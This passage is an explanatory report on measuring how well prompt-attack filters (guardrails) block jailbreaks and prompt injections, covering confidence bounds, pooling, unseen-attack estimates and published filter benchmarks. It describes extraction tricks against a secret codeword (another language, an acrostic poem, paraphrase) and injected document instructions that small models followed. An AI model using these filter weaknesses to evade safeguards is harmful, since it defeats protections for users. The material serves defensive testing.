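Chen and colleagues also found that how a method treats zeros affects what it tests next. On the same benchmark, their full method, which allows for uncertainty in the success rate of each group of similar tasks, used 13.2% of its trials on unsolved tasks. A version without that uncertainty used 0.19%. The full method's average error was 0.72 percentage points, compared with 1.33 for the other version, although the difference was small on the other three benchmarks. A filter developer who assumes that a measured rate of zero is the true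 rate may similarly stop testing that category.

### Borrowing from other categories

The bound of 31.2% for category H is based on only 8 of the 240 results. The company could instead give every category the corpus-wide rate of 2.5%, but that would ignore any differences between them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on deciding how many tests of a language model are enough, recommends a compromise called partial pooling, which combines each category's own results with those of the others. The smaller the category, the more its estimate depends on the other categories. The paper argues that this gives steadier estimates than treating each category separately or giving them all the same rate, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

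The method assumes that the category rates come from one shared distribution, as the beta-binomial model does for the rates of seeds. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) makes the same assumption for repeated tests of one AI system. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) makes it for benchmark scores and finds that this reduces the extra variability in scores on tasks with few questions.

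Suppose the company assumes that its category rates follow a Beta(1, 39) distribution. Its mean is 1/40, or 2.5%, and it carries about as much weight as 40 prompts. After 0 false allows in 8 prompts, the distribution for category H becomes Beta(1, 47):

mean = 1 ÷ 48 = 2.1%

95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/47) = 6.2%

| Category | False allows | Upper bound without pooling | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% upper limit |
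|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 60 | 14.6% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| B | 2 of 50 | 12.1% | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| C | 0 of 40 | 7.2% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| H | 0 of 8 | 31.2% | 2.1% | 6.2% |

Pooling gives a more sensible ranking of the categories. Category C has a lower estimate than category H, and role-play, which had four misses, now has the highest upper limit in the table.

However, as with the prior based on the company's previous filter, very little of the improvement comes from testing category H. Beta(1, 39) has an upper limit of 7.4% before any testing, and the eight clean results lower it only to 6.2%. The rest of the drop from 31.2% comes from assuming that misleading formatting resembles the other techniques. This means assuming that nobody has a reason to expect category H to be unusual and that large differences between categories are rare. Under Beta(1, 39), only 1.6% of categories have a rate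 above 10%.

The company can't check this properly with eight categories, six of which have no misses. Many different distributions would fit those results about equally well, so the weight of 40 prompts is chosen rather than estimated from the data.

### How much categories differ

POLY-GUARD is large enough to show how much a real filter's false-allow rate varies between categories. WildGuard's rate averaged 15.0% over the 12 Reddit categories. It missed none of the unsafe intellectual-property examples but 78.8% of those about age and eligibility. Over the 23 Instagram categories, its rate ranged from 1.6% for cybersecurity and malicious code to 48.4% for identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues report wide variation between categories across the filters they tested, so WildGuard's variation wasn't unusual.

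WildGuard's average is higher, so a fair check of the assumption uses a distribution similar in shape to Beta(1, 39) but with a mean of 15%. That distribution would produce a rate of 78.8% or more in about one in 6,000 categories. WildGuard had one such rate among the 12 Reddit categories. Someone who pooled these categories on that assumption would have badly underestimated how much their rates could differ.

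The Instagram rates are less extreme. A beta distribution with the same average and spread is roughly Beta(1.3, 7.5), which carries as much weight as about nine prompts instead of 40. With this prior, 0 of 8 gives an estimate of about 8% and an upper limit of about 20%, which is lower than 31.2% but well above 6.2%.

The optimistic prior is most dangerous for moderately weak categories. A category with a miss rate of 78.8% will almost certainly show at least one miss in a small test, but one with a miss rate of 23.2%, such as intellectual property on Instagram for WildGuard, has a 12% chance of showing no misses in 8 attacks. With the Beta(1, 39) prior, the tester would then report an upper limit of 6.2%, about a quarter of the true rate. The unpooled upper limit of 31.2% would still be above the true rate.

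The company may see smaller differences between its categories than these results show. POLY-GUARD sorts prompts by harm, and some of its platform rules cover content that many filters were probably never trained to block. For example, all 19 filters missed at least two-thirds of the unsafe examples about age and eligibility on Reddit. The company's categories are attack techniques, and miss rates could vary less or more across those than across types of harm.

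The shared failure on age and eligibility also suggests a better way to pool. If every other filter has done poorly in a category, their results there predict a new filter's rate in that category better than its own results in unrelated categories do. Chen and colleagues do something similar when they group coding tasks with identical records across earlier agents and share information within each group. A filter tester could likewise share information across categories where other filters have had similar failure rates.

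The prior could instead permit large differences when the data support them, as in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*. But eight clean results can't show that a category is unusually bad, so this would do little to protect against a hidden weakness in category H. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to test next, but a safety claim about misleading formatting should rest on the unpooled bound or on more prompts.

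### One bound for all six zeros

The company might instead combine the six clean categories into one sample, with 0 false allows in 130 prompts. The exact upper bound is then 2.3%, which looks much better than any of the six separate bounds.

The 2.3% bound applies to the average rate over the six categories, weighted by number of prompts, and it holds even if their rates differ. For a given average, a clean result is most likely when all the rates are equal, so differences between them only make the bound more conservative.

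But the average can be low even when the filter is very weak against one category. Suppose the filter allows 31.2% of attacks in category H (misleading formatting) and none in the other five. Category H has only 8 of the 130 prompts, so the weighted average is 1.9%, which is below 2.3%. Attackers won't keep to those proportions, and if half of the attacks in these six categories used misleading formatting, 15.6% would get through.

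The company's choice of categories is also a problem, because the 5% chance of error holds only if it decided to combine these six before seeing the results. Suppose all eight categories have a true rate of 2.5%, and the company always combines whichever ones let no attacks through in the test. Its bound would then be below 2.5%, and therefore wrong, in 28% of tests. To get a valid bound for these six, the company would have to test them again with new prompts. From the existing data, it can safely report the 4.9% bound for the whole corpus.

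### Reporting the worst type of attack

Makers of fingerprint and face readers have a similar problem, because a reader may detect most kinds of fake but fail on one. The international standard for testing these readers, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection*, 2023), sorts fakes into "species" by how they are made. Fake fingerprints made from the same material by the same method belong to one species, even if they copy different people's fingers.

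The standard's basic error rate is the share of attacks using a single species that the detector wrongly accepts as genuine. It corresponds to a filter's false-allow rate for one category. A second measure is the highest such rate among species at a given level of attacker skill and resources, so it reveals a species that always works even when the average error rate is low.

ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems tested on ten species of attack. The first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of the attacks from each species. In a security analysis, the first system is worse despite its higher average, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can use it every time. The first would be better only if something else prevented attackers from using that species.

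This argument applies to prompt filters, perhaps even more strongly, because an attacker can switch techniques by typing a different prompt. In the example, the measured rate is 2.5% across the whole corpus but 6.7% for an attacker who has discovered that role-play works best.

Certification rules can limit the attack success rate both overall and for each attack species. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its passwordless login standards, also certifies software that checks identity by comparing a person's face with an identity document. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) allows attacks to succeed at most 7% of the time for each species and 4% over all species. The tests cover 14 species and use 15 people.

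The company's filter would meet both limits, with measured miss rates of 2.5% overall and 6.7% for role-play. One more role-play miss would raise that category's rate to 8.3% and fail the filter. Category H would pass with no misses but fail with one, because one in eight is 12.5%. When categories are this small, a filter can pass or fail a worst-category rule by chance.

A biometric test with few people can have the same problem. If repeated attempts with the same person always had the same outcome, a species that failed with all 15 people could still have a true success rate as high as 18.1%, the same bound as for category F.

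Measuring the worst type reliably therefore requires enough tests of every type. ISO/IEC notes that the number of attacks required grows in proportion to the number of types. The company would need 480 prompts, twice its present corpus, to give all eight categories as many as role-play has.

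## Why zeros in every category are not complete coverage

Suppose the company fixes the weaknesses behind its six false allows, writes 240 new attack prompts with the same number in each category, and tests the filter again. The filter blocks all of them, so every row of the table has a zero, and the exact upper bound on the false-allow rate for this mix of prompts is 1.2%. The company now wants to announce that its filter covers all attacks.

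Even if the filter had blocked 10,000 prompts in every category, that announcement would still depend on the assumptions that the prompts in each category represent the category, that the eight categories include every kind of attack, and that future attacks will resemble present ones.

### How each assumption can fail

In this example, a developer gives a model a harmless codeword, "pelican", and tells it to keep the word secret. An attack is any prompt meant to extract the codeword, and the filter is supposed to block these prompts.

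The tester's "switch of language" category has 15 prompts, all in French or Spanish, and the filter blocks every one. Then a user asks in Finnish and gets through. The zero was accurate for French and Spanish, but the category's name implied that it covered other languages too. Another thousand prompts in French and Spanish would have lowered the upper bound on the rate of successful attacks without revealing that the filter misses Finnish.

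Another user asks for a seven-line poem in which the first letters of the lines spell the secret. The table has no row for this attack because the tester never thought of it. Adding a row called "other" would give every possible attack a category, but the tester could fill that row only with prompts that somebody has already thought of.

Suppose the corpus was a perfect sample of the attacks people were making on the day of the test. After release, users notice that the filter blocks any prompt containing "codeword", so they ask for "that thing you're keeping to yourself" instead. Nobody was writing such prompts on the day of the test, and people write them now because of how the filter works.

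### Test attacks and real attacks

Kaur states the problem formally, with Q as the distribution of the test prompts and P as the distribution of the prompts the system will receive in use. Finding no failures among prompts drawn from Q puts an upper bound on the failure rate under Q, but not on the rate under P unless the tester adds an assumption that links the two distributions.

One example proves this. Suppose a filter allows every attack of one kind, which makes up 0.1% of Q but 90% of P, and blocks everything else. The false-allow rate is then 0.1% under Q and 90% under P. A test of 240 independent prompts drawn from Q has a 79% chance of finding no false allows. The tester would see the same zeros if P and Q were identical and the filter were excellent.

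The simplest linking assumption is that real attacks fall into the same categories as the test prompts, only in different proportions. The tester can then weight each category's rate by its share of real attacks, as in the earlier calculation that raised the company's rate from 2.5% to 5.2%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which two testers measure accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same program, because one uses mostly pictures of cats and the other mostly pictures of dogs. Reweighting either tester's results to match the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7%.

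The company can reweight its upper bounds in the same way. If half of all real attacks use misleading formatting (category H), that category's 31.2% bound contributes 15.6 percentage points to the bound for real attacks.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate the bound for the whole mix. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the categories' shares of real attacks, n₁, n₂ and so on the numbers of clean tests, and q₁, q₂ and so on the unknown false-allow rates. The upper bound is the largest value of

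p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

among all the sets of rates that had at least a 5% chance of producing the clean result:

(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … ≥ 0.05

If the other seven categories share the remaining half of real attacks in their old proportions, the overall miss rate is highest when all the weakness is in category H. The bound for the whole mix is therefore also 15.6%, compared with 1.2% when real attacks have the same mix as the corpus. More clean results in the other seven categories would not lower the 15.6% bound.

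Bishop and Povyakalo developed the method for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, but only six of the tests belong to the rarest class. If real demands on the system have the same mix as the tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound is 4.0%. Adding 300 tests in that class would reduce the bound to 0.22%. Similarly, the company could bring its own bound back to 1.2% with 112 more clean results in category H.

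These calculations work only if the tester knows the real proportions or can put limits on them. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a more general condition for testing on one distribution, Q, and making a claim about another, P. The tester must know the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for each input x in the test, and that ratio must never exceed some limit B. The rate under P is then at most B times the rate under Q. In the example where one kind of attack made up 0.1% of Q and 90% of P, its ratio is 900, so a bound of 1.2% under Q gives no useful bound under P.

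A tester who chooses the prompts can know Q, but P is much harder to know. Kaur compared two popular attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries people had typed into chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do, but it does not show whether they resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and argues that building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks.

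### Empty cells

If real attackers use something that has no chance of appearing in the test, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) has no limit. Such gaps are hard to avoid once a tester considers combinations of attack features. Suppose the company sorts attacks by its 8 techniques and also by 15 types of harm, 20 languages and 5 contexts, such as a chat window or an email that an AI agent reads. That makes 12,000 cells. The company's 240 prompts can fill at most 240 of them, so at least 98% are empty. Even a corpus of 30,000 attacks would average only 2.5 per cell.

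The false-allow rate in an empty cell is 0/0, which is undefined, not zero. A program that only counts false allows will print 0 both for a cell where the filter blocked 40 attacks and for one that nobody tested. But the upper bound on the rate is 7.2% after 40 clean results, 95% after one, and 100% after none.

Empty cells also limit how low the upper bound can go. If 5% of real attacks fall in cells without any test prompts, the filter could allow all of those attacks and still get a clean result, so the upper bound on the share of real attacks it lets through can't fall below 5%, however many prompts the company tests elsewhere. With 240 clean results that represent the other 95% of attacks, the upper bound would be 6.2%.

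This is a worst case, and a filter will rarely fail in every cell that nobody tested. One that blocks encoded requests in English and French will probably block some in Spanish. Many cells may also contain hardly any real attacks. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors by 14 activities, six levels of tilt and three levels of movement. Only 78 of the 252 possible combinations occurred. Some of the other 174 may be physically impossible and others just uncommon. The number of empty cells is therefore a poor measure of risk, and how often a real attack will land in one would be a more useful measure.

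### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians call this probability the missing mass: the chance that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. The usual estimate is named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom Good credited with the idea:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose the company has a log of 200 real attacks, each using one technique, and 14 techniques appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is 14/200, so there is about a 7% chance that the next attack will use a technique that isn't in the log.

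An analyst can estimate how likely the next attack is to use an unseen technique from the techniques that appear only once in the log. If the analyst removes one of the 200 attacks, its technique will be missing from the other 199 only if that technique appears once in the full log. That is true of 14 attacks, or 7%. The next attack will be in almost the same position relative to the full log, so the chance that its technique is new is also about 7%.

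The estimate does not show how many techniques are missing. The company's 7% could be spread over 20 unseen techniques or 2,000. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) explains the difference between the missing mass and the number of species through the example of Alexander Corbet, a naturalist who spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya in the early 1940s. Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip. The missing mass is the answer for a trip that catches one butterfly, while the answer for a trip that never ends depends on the total number of species.

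The 7% isn't a false-allow rate either, since the filter may block techniques the company has never seen. If it allowed all of them, the overall rate would rise by about seven percentage points.

With only 200 observations, the estimate could also be a long way off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good-Turing to study facts that appear once in a model's training data, quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With N observations, there is a probability of at least 1 − γ that the error is no more than

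1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

For 200 observations and 95% confidence, this comes to 36 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a missing mass of up to 43%. Errors are usually much smaller than the guarantee allows, but they can be large when the estimate depends on a handful of rare kinds. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. Three of its answers came up only once, so the estimate was 20%. A fourth such answer would have raised it to 27%.

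### Missing mass in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods from ecology to software testing. Böhme tested a widely used image library with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to crash it. The "species" were the paths an input could take through the code, together with whether the library crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library had not crashed, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would do something new was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. A first crash would count as something new, so its probability could be no higher than the true chance of something new. Twelve hours later, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

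The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. Böhme replies that testing can show their absence with a certain probability, and that one can estimate this probability. This improves on reporting "no crashes", but Böhme notes that the statistics apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, so in Kaur's terms they describe Q.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) get closer to P by replacing the fuzzer with beta testers. They treat each problem a tester runs into as a draw from the user population, so bugs on a sign-in screen count for more than bugs in an obscure menu. They divide the number of bugs reported only once by the total number of reports to estimate the chance that a user will encounter a bug that testing missed.

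This estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, it fell below the true value in 43% of samples. A 95% upper bound should fall below the true value in at most 5% of samples.

Li and colleagues give an upper bound on the chance that a test of an AI system finds a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. Their method resembles a gambler betting that this chance is below some level, say 10%. In a simplified version, each test without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and each test with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. A gambler who does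 reach it has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that the chance is below 10%.

The full method combines many bet sizes and starting times. Li and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 records of AI coding agents at work, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to get the upper bound on the missing mass below 10%, so a company with a log of 200 attacks is unlikely to be able to prove that its own missing mass is small.

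Real attacks often combine techniques, for example by putting a role-play in another language and encoding part of it. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that this can ruin the simple estimate. In their imaginary program, the hundredth test run enters a long section of code for the first time, and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, and the three they find give an estimate of 3%. Similarly, if the 14 techniques in the company's log had appeared in only 9 attacks, because some attacks combined several, the better estimate would be 9/200, or 4.5%.

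In machine learning, Pal and colleagues extend the idea to cover both absent and rare situations. Their "blind-spot mass" is the probability of encountering a situation that has fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. When they divide situations finely and set that number at five, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both the motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions.

The paper presents this as a Good-Turing method, but its results are based on the observed frequencies, which give anything unseen a probability of zero. The blind-spot mass for situations with no examples would therefore always be zero, however small the dataset. This is the same mistake as reading 0 of 8 as a false-allow rate of 0%.

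### Why a corpus with quotas gives no estimate

Good-Turing needs observations that occur in the proportions the process of interest naturally produces, and a curated corpus doesn't provide them. The company wrote between 8 and 60 prompts for each technique, so no technique appears exactly once and the estimate is 0/240, or 0%. If it had instead written one prompt for each of 240 techniques, every technique would appear once and the estimate would be 100%. Both figures reflect how the company planned its prompts, not how attackers behave. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas give the same warning about bug databases with one entry per bug.

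A log of real traffic can also be misleading. If the company records only the attacks its filter blocks, a technique the filter always allows will never enter the log, and the estimate will leave out the techniques that matter most. To avoid this, the company would have to find attacks without relying on the filter, for example by having people read a random sample of all prompts. Because attacks are rare, those people might have to read a great many harmless prompts.

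The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the company treats every distinct wording in its log as a kind, all 200 attacks may be unique, which would make the estimate 100%. If it uses a few broad techniques that each appear many times, the estimate is zero. The 7% came from a definition between these two. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem, where software that groups texts by shared words puts some paraphrases in separate groups. This inflates the number of kinds seen once, and therefore the estimate of the missing mass.

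No definition of a new failure suits every purpose. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could count a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. Two of a filter's false allows would then be of the same kind if one repair stops both. Ten paraphrases of one trick would count as one failure, but attacks that look alike would count separately if they need different repairs.

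Even with a good definition, the missing mass does not account for differences in severity between new failures. Li and colleagues point out that an event too rare for any feasible test to detect could still do enormous damage, and that no sampling-based method can rule this out.

### Attackers who have seen the filter

All these estimates assume that the next attack comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Suppose somebody discovers the poem trick and posts it online, and a week later half of all attacks use it. The 7% estimate may have been right when the company made it, but it doesn't apply to that week. Attackers also drop the techniques the filter blocks and copy those it allows, so the distribution shifts towards the filter's weaknesses, including any in cells the company never tested.

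Li and colleagues' guarantee requires that the chance of a new kind of failure never rises as testing continues, which is true when the target distribution is fixed. They note that if this chance could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, past results would give no information about future ones.

Software testers have met a mild form of this problem with fuzzers that learn from their own results. Such a fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and builds on them, so its chance of finding a particular bug grows over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates of risk are then substantially too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing even though reaching the intended level of safety would take orders of magnitude longer. The researchers developed estimates that correct for this, but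 they could analyse how the fuzzer learns, and nobody has a comparable description of how human attackers learn.

Some attackers don't adapt and just paste in prompts they found online. A recent log may be a reasonable guide to what they will send over the next few weeks. The proportions in the log hardly matter for an attacker who studies the filter to find a way through, because one weak cell is enough, however rare it was in past traffic.

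## How filters perform on attacks outside the corpus

Several researchers have tested filters on attacks unlike those in their training or tuning data. The results vary widely, even between filters in the same study. Some filters did about as well as they had on familiar attacks, while others went from missing one attack in ten to missing most.

### Newly written prompts

The largest drop in accuracy was in Young's test of ten filters, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, where Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the 1,300 public prompts but only 33.8% of the 145 new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that performance on new prompts should count for more than overall accuracy.

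These accuracies include harmless prompts, which make up 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one. A filter that allows almost everything will therefore score better on the public set even if it is no better at blocking the attacks there. Young's other results allow an estimate of the share of attacks each filter blocked in each set, assuming that the filter did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

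| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Attacks blocked, public (estimate) | Attacks blocked, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

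LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it blocked about a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so the fall comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard got worse at catching attacks. The share it failed to block rose from about 9% to about 70%, far more than the 8-point margin of error Young gives for 145 prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small drop does little to recommend it, since it blocked only about half of the attacks in either set, counting outputs without a verdict as failures.

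Young suggests that some filters may have been trained on the public prompts (contamination), but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. It is plausible because anyone training a filter could have downloaded the same collections. But the filters as a group misclassified more than half of the prompts in one public jailbreak collection, so publication alone does not make a prompt easy to catch.

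The new prompts may also be harder. Many public prompts state a harmful aim openly, whereas more than half of the new ones are framed as academic research or corporate work. A filter trained on neither set could therefore still do worse on the new one. Separating the two explanations would require testing the filters on new prompts written in the style of the public ones.

Young also warns that the new prompts may favour styles of attack expected to succeed. Some of the prompts hardly look like attacks. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the deadline because their grandmother has died. A shop might want its chatbot to resist that plea, but a general safety filter has no obvious reason to block it. But such prompts probably don't explain the whole drop. Even if 27 of the 135 new prompts were like this and Qwen3Guard allowed all of them, it would still have allowed about 63% of the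 other 108.

The results for individual types of new attack are much less certain, because six of the new categories have only ten prompts each. The combined error rates published for three of these categories are all multiples of 1/90, so they probably pool nine filters' results on the same ten prompts, which provides less information than testing 90 different prompts would.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

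A tester can also get unfamiliar attacks by keeping an entire existing dataset out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The filters were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activity as it processed a prompt.

The usual test shuffles all the prompts together and splits them into five parts. The classifier trains on four parts and is scored on the fifth, and each part takes a turn as the test. Because of the shuffling, the classifier has nearly always trained on other prompts from the same dataset as the one it is judging. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this:

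1. Set aside one entire dataset.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had a turn, then combine the results.

For this test, Fomin merged two datasets that shared the same instructions to the model, which left 17.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For classifiers reading Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The harmless prompt therefore scored above the attack in about 9% of pairs when whole datasets were left out, compared with 0.4% under random splits. With three other language models, random splits overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

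AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it can't be converted into a false-allow rate. But some of the datasets contain only attacks, and for those, accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of attacks caught. One is Mosscap, a large set of attempts to make a model reveal a password. A classifier trained on part of Mosscap missed 0.5% of the attacks in another part. When trained without any Mosscap prompts, it missed 20.6%. The two figures come from different samples, but both samples are large.

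The change was much smaller for some datasets. On SafeGuard, which mixes attacks with harmless prompts, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The classifier also blocked more harmless text when the source was new to it. The false-block rate for emails from the company Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the classifier had not trained on any of them.

One possible reason is that the classifiers learn to recognise datasets. Every Mosscap prompt comes with the same instructions about a secret password, so a classifier could learn to block anything accompanied by those instructions without learning much about the attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time. Six datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises one of these can label its prompts correctly.

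This may not be the main cause. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with substantial numbers of both attacks and harmless prompts. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts explain the gap. The datasets also contain different attacks, and a classifier may not have learned to detect the ones missing from its training data. Either way, testing on a random split of a company's own corpus measures how the filter handles more prompts from the same sources.

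Category labels were poor predictors of the results. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but when each was left out in turn, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. A company that filled its "harmful requests" category from AdvBench would have measured a false-allow rate of 9%, compared with 57% if it had used HarmBench. The sets contain 520 and 400 prompts, respectively, so chance can't explain a difference this large.

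The classifier did even worse when both sets were left out together, because it had no other dataset devoted to harmful requests to learn from. The share it caught across the two fell from about 71% to 45%.

A filter that misses no attacks in one large dataset can still miss many in another with the same label. Fomin classes both InjecAgent, where the malicious instructions are hidden in the output of software tools, and LLMail, where they are in emails, as indirect prompt injection. One version of the classifier caught all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent. If those attacks were independent, the exact upper bound on the false-allow rate would be 0.3%. The same version missed 41.6% of the attacks in LLMail.

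ProtectAI Guard v2, a filter that anyone can download, varied even more across categories. It caught every one of the roughly 10,000 password attacks, but only 8% of the indirect injections and none of the harmful requests. Its developers trained it to detect prompt injection, so its result on harmful requests is not surprising. The perfect score on password attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the filter may have flagged the instructions to the model rather than the attacks. Fomin gave it each conversation as plain text, and all the password attacks came with the same instructions. Harmless questions with those instructions would have tested this, but the dataset contains none.

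Testing a filter on a held-out dataset can still make it look better than it would be in use, because the remaining datasets may closely resemble the held-out one if they were built by similar methods. Fomin also points out that the test does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter, since the held-out prompts were written without reference to it.

### Other kinds of attack at a fixed threshold

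In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested three publicly available filters without further training. Each filter had a single threshold for all tests, set to block 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset. The table gives the false-allow rates for four kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Attacks | ProtectAI Guard v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) |
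|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreak | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scam or misinformation inserted in a document | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instruction in a document that changes the model's task | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

Every filter missed more than half of the direct injections, even though these came from the same dataset as the harmless prompts used to set the thresholds. All three did far better on jailbreaks, which came from a different dataset. Biswas thinks this is because jailbreaks resemble the attacks the filters were trained to catch. The jailbreak results alone would make the larger Prompt Guard look nearly perfect, but it missed more than two-thirds of the instructions that changed the model's task.

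The filters would miss more of the attacks in documents if they were set to block only a tolerable share of harmless documents. At its fixed threshold, ProtectAI's filter blocked 39.7% of harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to block only 1% of them, the filter missed 99.3% of the task-changing instructions. The larger Prompt Guard missed 96.0% after the same adjustment.

The filters also gave the missed attacks very low scores. Biswas measures the filters' confidence in these misses by subtracting each score from 1 and averaging the results. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Much of this high confidence follows from the thresholds, which were only 0.004 to 0.028. An attack is missed only if it scores below the threshold, so even a borderline miss would count as high-confidence on this measure.

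But most misses scored well below the threshold. Their average scores ranged from about 0.001 to 0.007, which is two to thirty times lower than the threshold, depending on the filter and kind of attack. Sending prompts that score just below the threshold to a human reviewer would therefore probably not catch many of these attacks.

Biswas then checked whether the missed attacks could affect a real model. Two small Qwen models received the 210 documents containing attacks, with no other defence in place, and followed the hidden instructions 41% and 43% of the time. On the larger model, 38% of the attacks that ProtectAI's filter had missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it had caught. For the larger Prompt Guard, the figures were 44% for missed attacks and 37% for caught ones. Some of the missed attacks did work, then, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference in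 success rate between missed and caught attacks.

ProtectAI's filter missed 64% of the attacks that succeeded on the larger model, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed 97%. Success here means only that the model followed the hidden instructions. The instructions that worked every time were to substitute emoji, which a user might find annoying rather than harmful. The same weakness could let through more damaging instructions, but these tests don't measure how often.

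The documents and attacks came from BIPIA, and an earlier version of Biswas's experiment used its full set of attacks. Many were ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, that a filter could reasonably allow, so the final test left them out. Counting these duds as missed attacks inflates the miss rate, so rates for the whole of BIPIA may be too high, including those that dominate Lan and colleagues' pooled results.

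### The same request with documents added

A filter can classify the same attack differently on different occasions. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change how a filter classifies a harmful request.

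The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and ran each one through five filters twice, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia. Three of the filters were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, general language models prompted to act as filters. All five ran at the setting that minimises randomness, so changes in verdict should come mainly from the added text.

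The filters changed between 3% and 24% of their verdicts, with an average of 10.9%. On average, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong, and the false-allow rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. About 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, which implies that its false-allow rate rose by about 19 percentage points.

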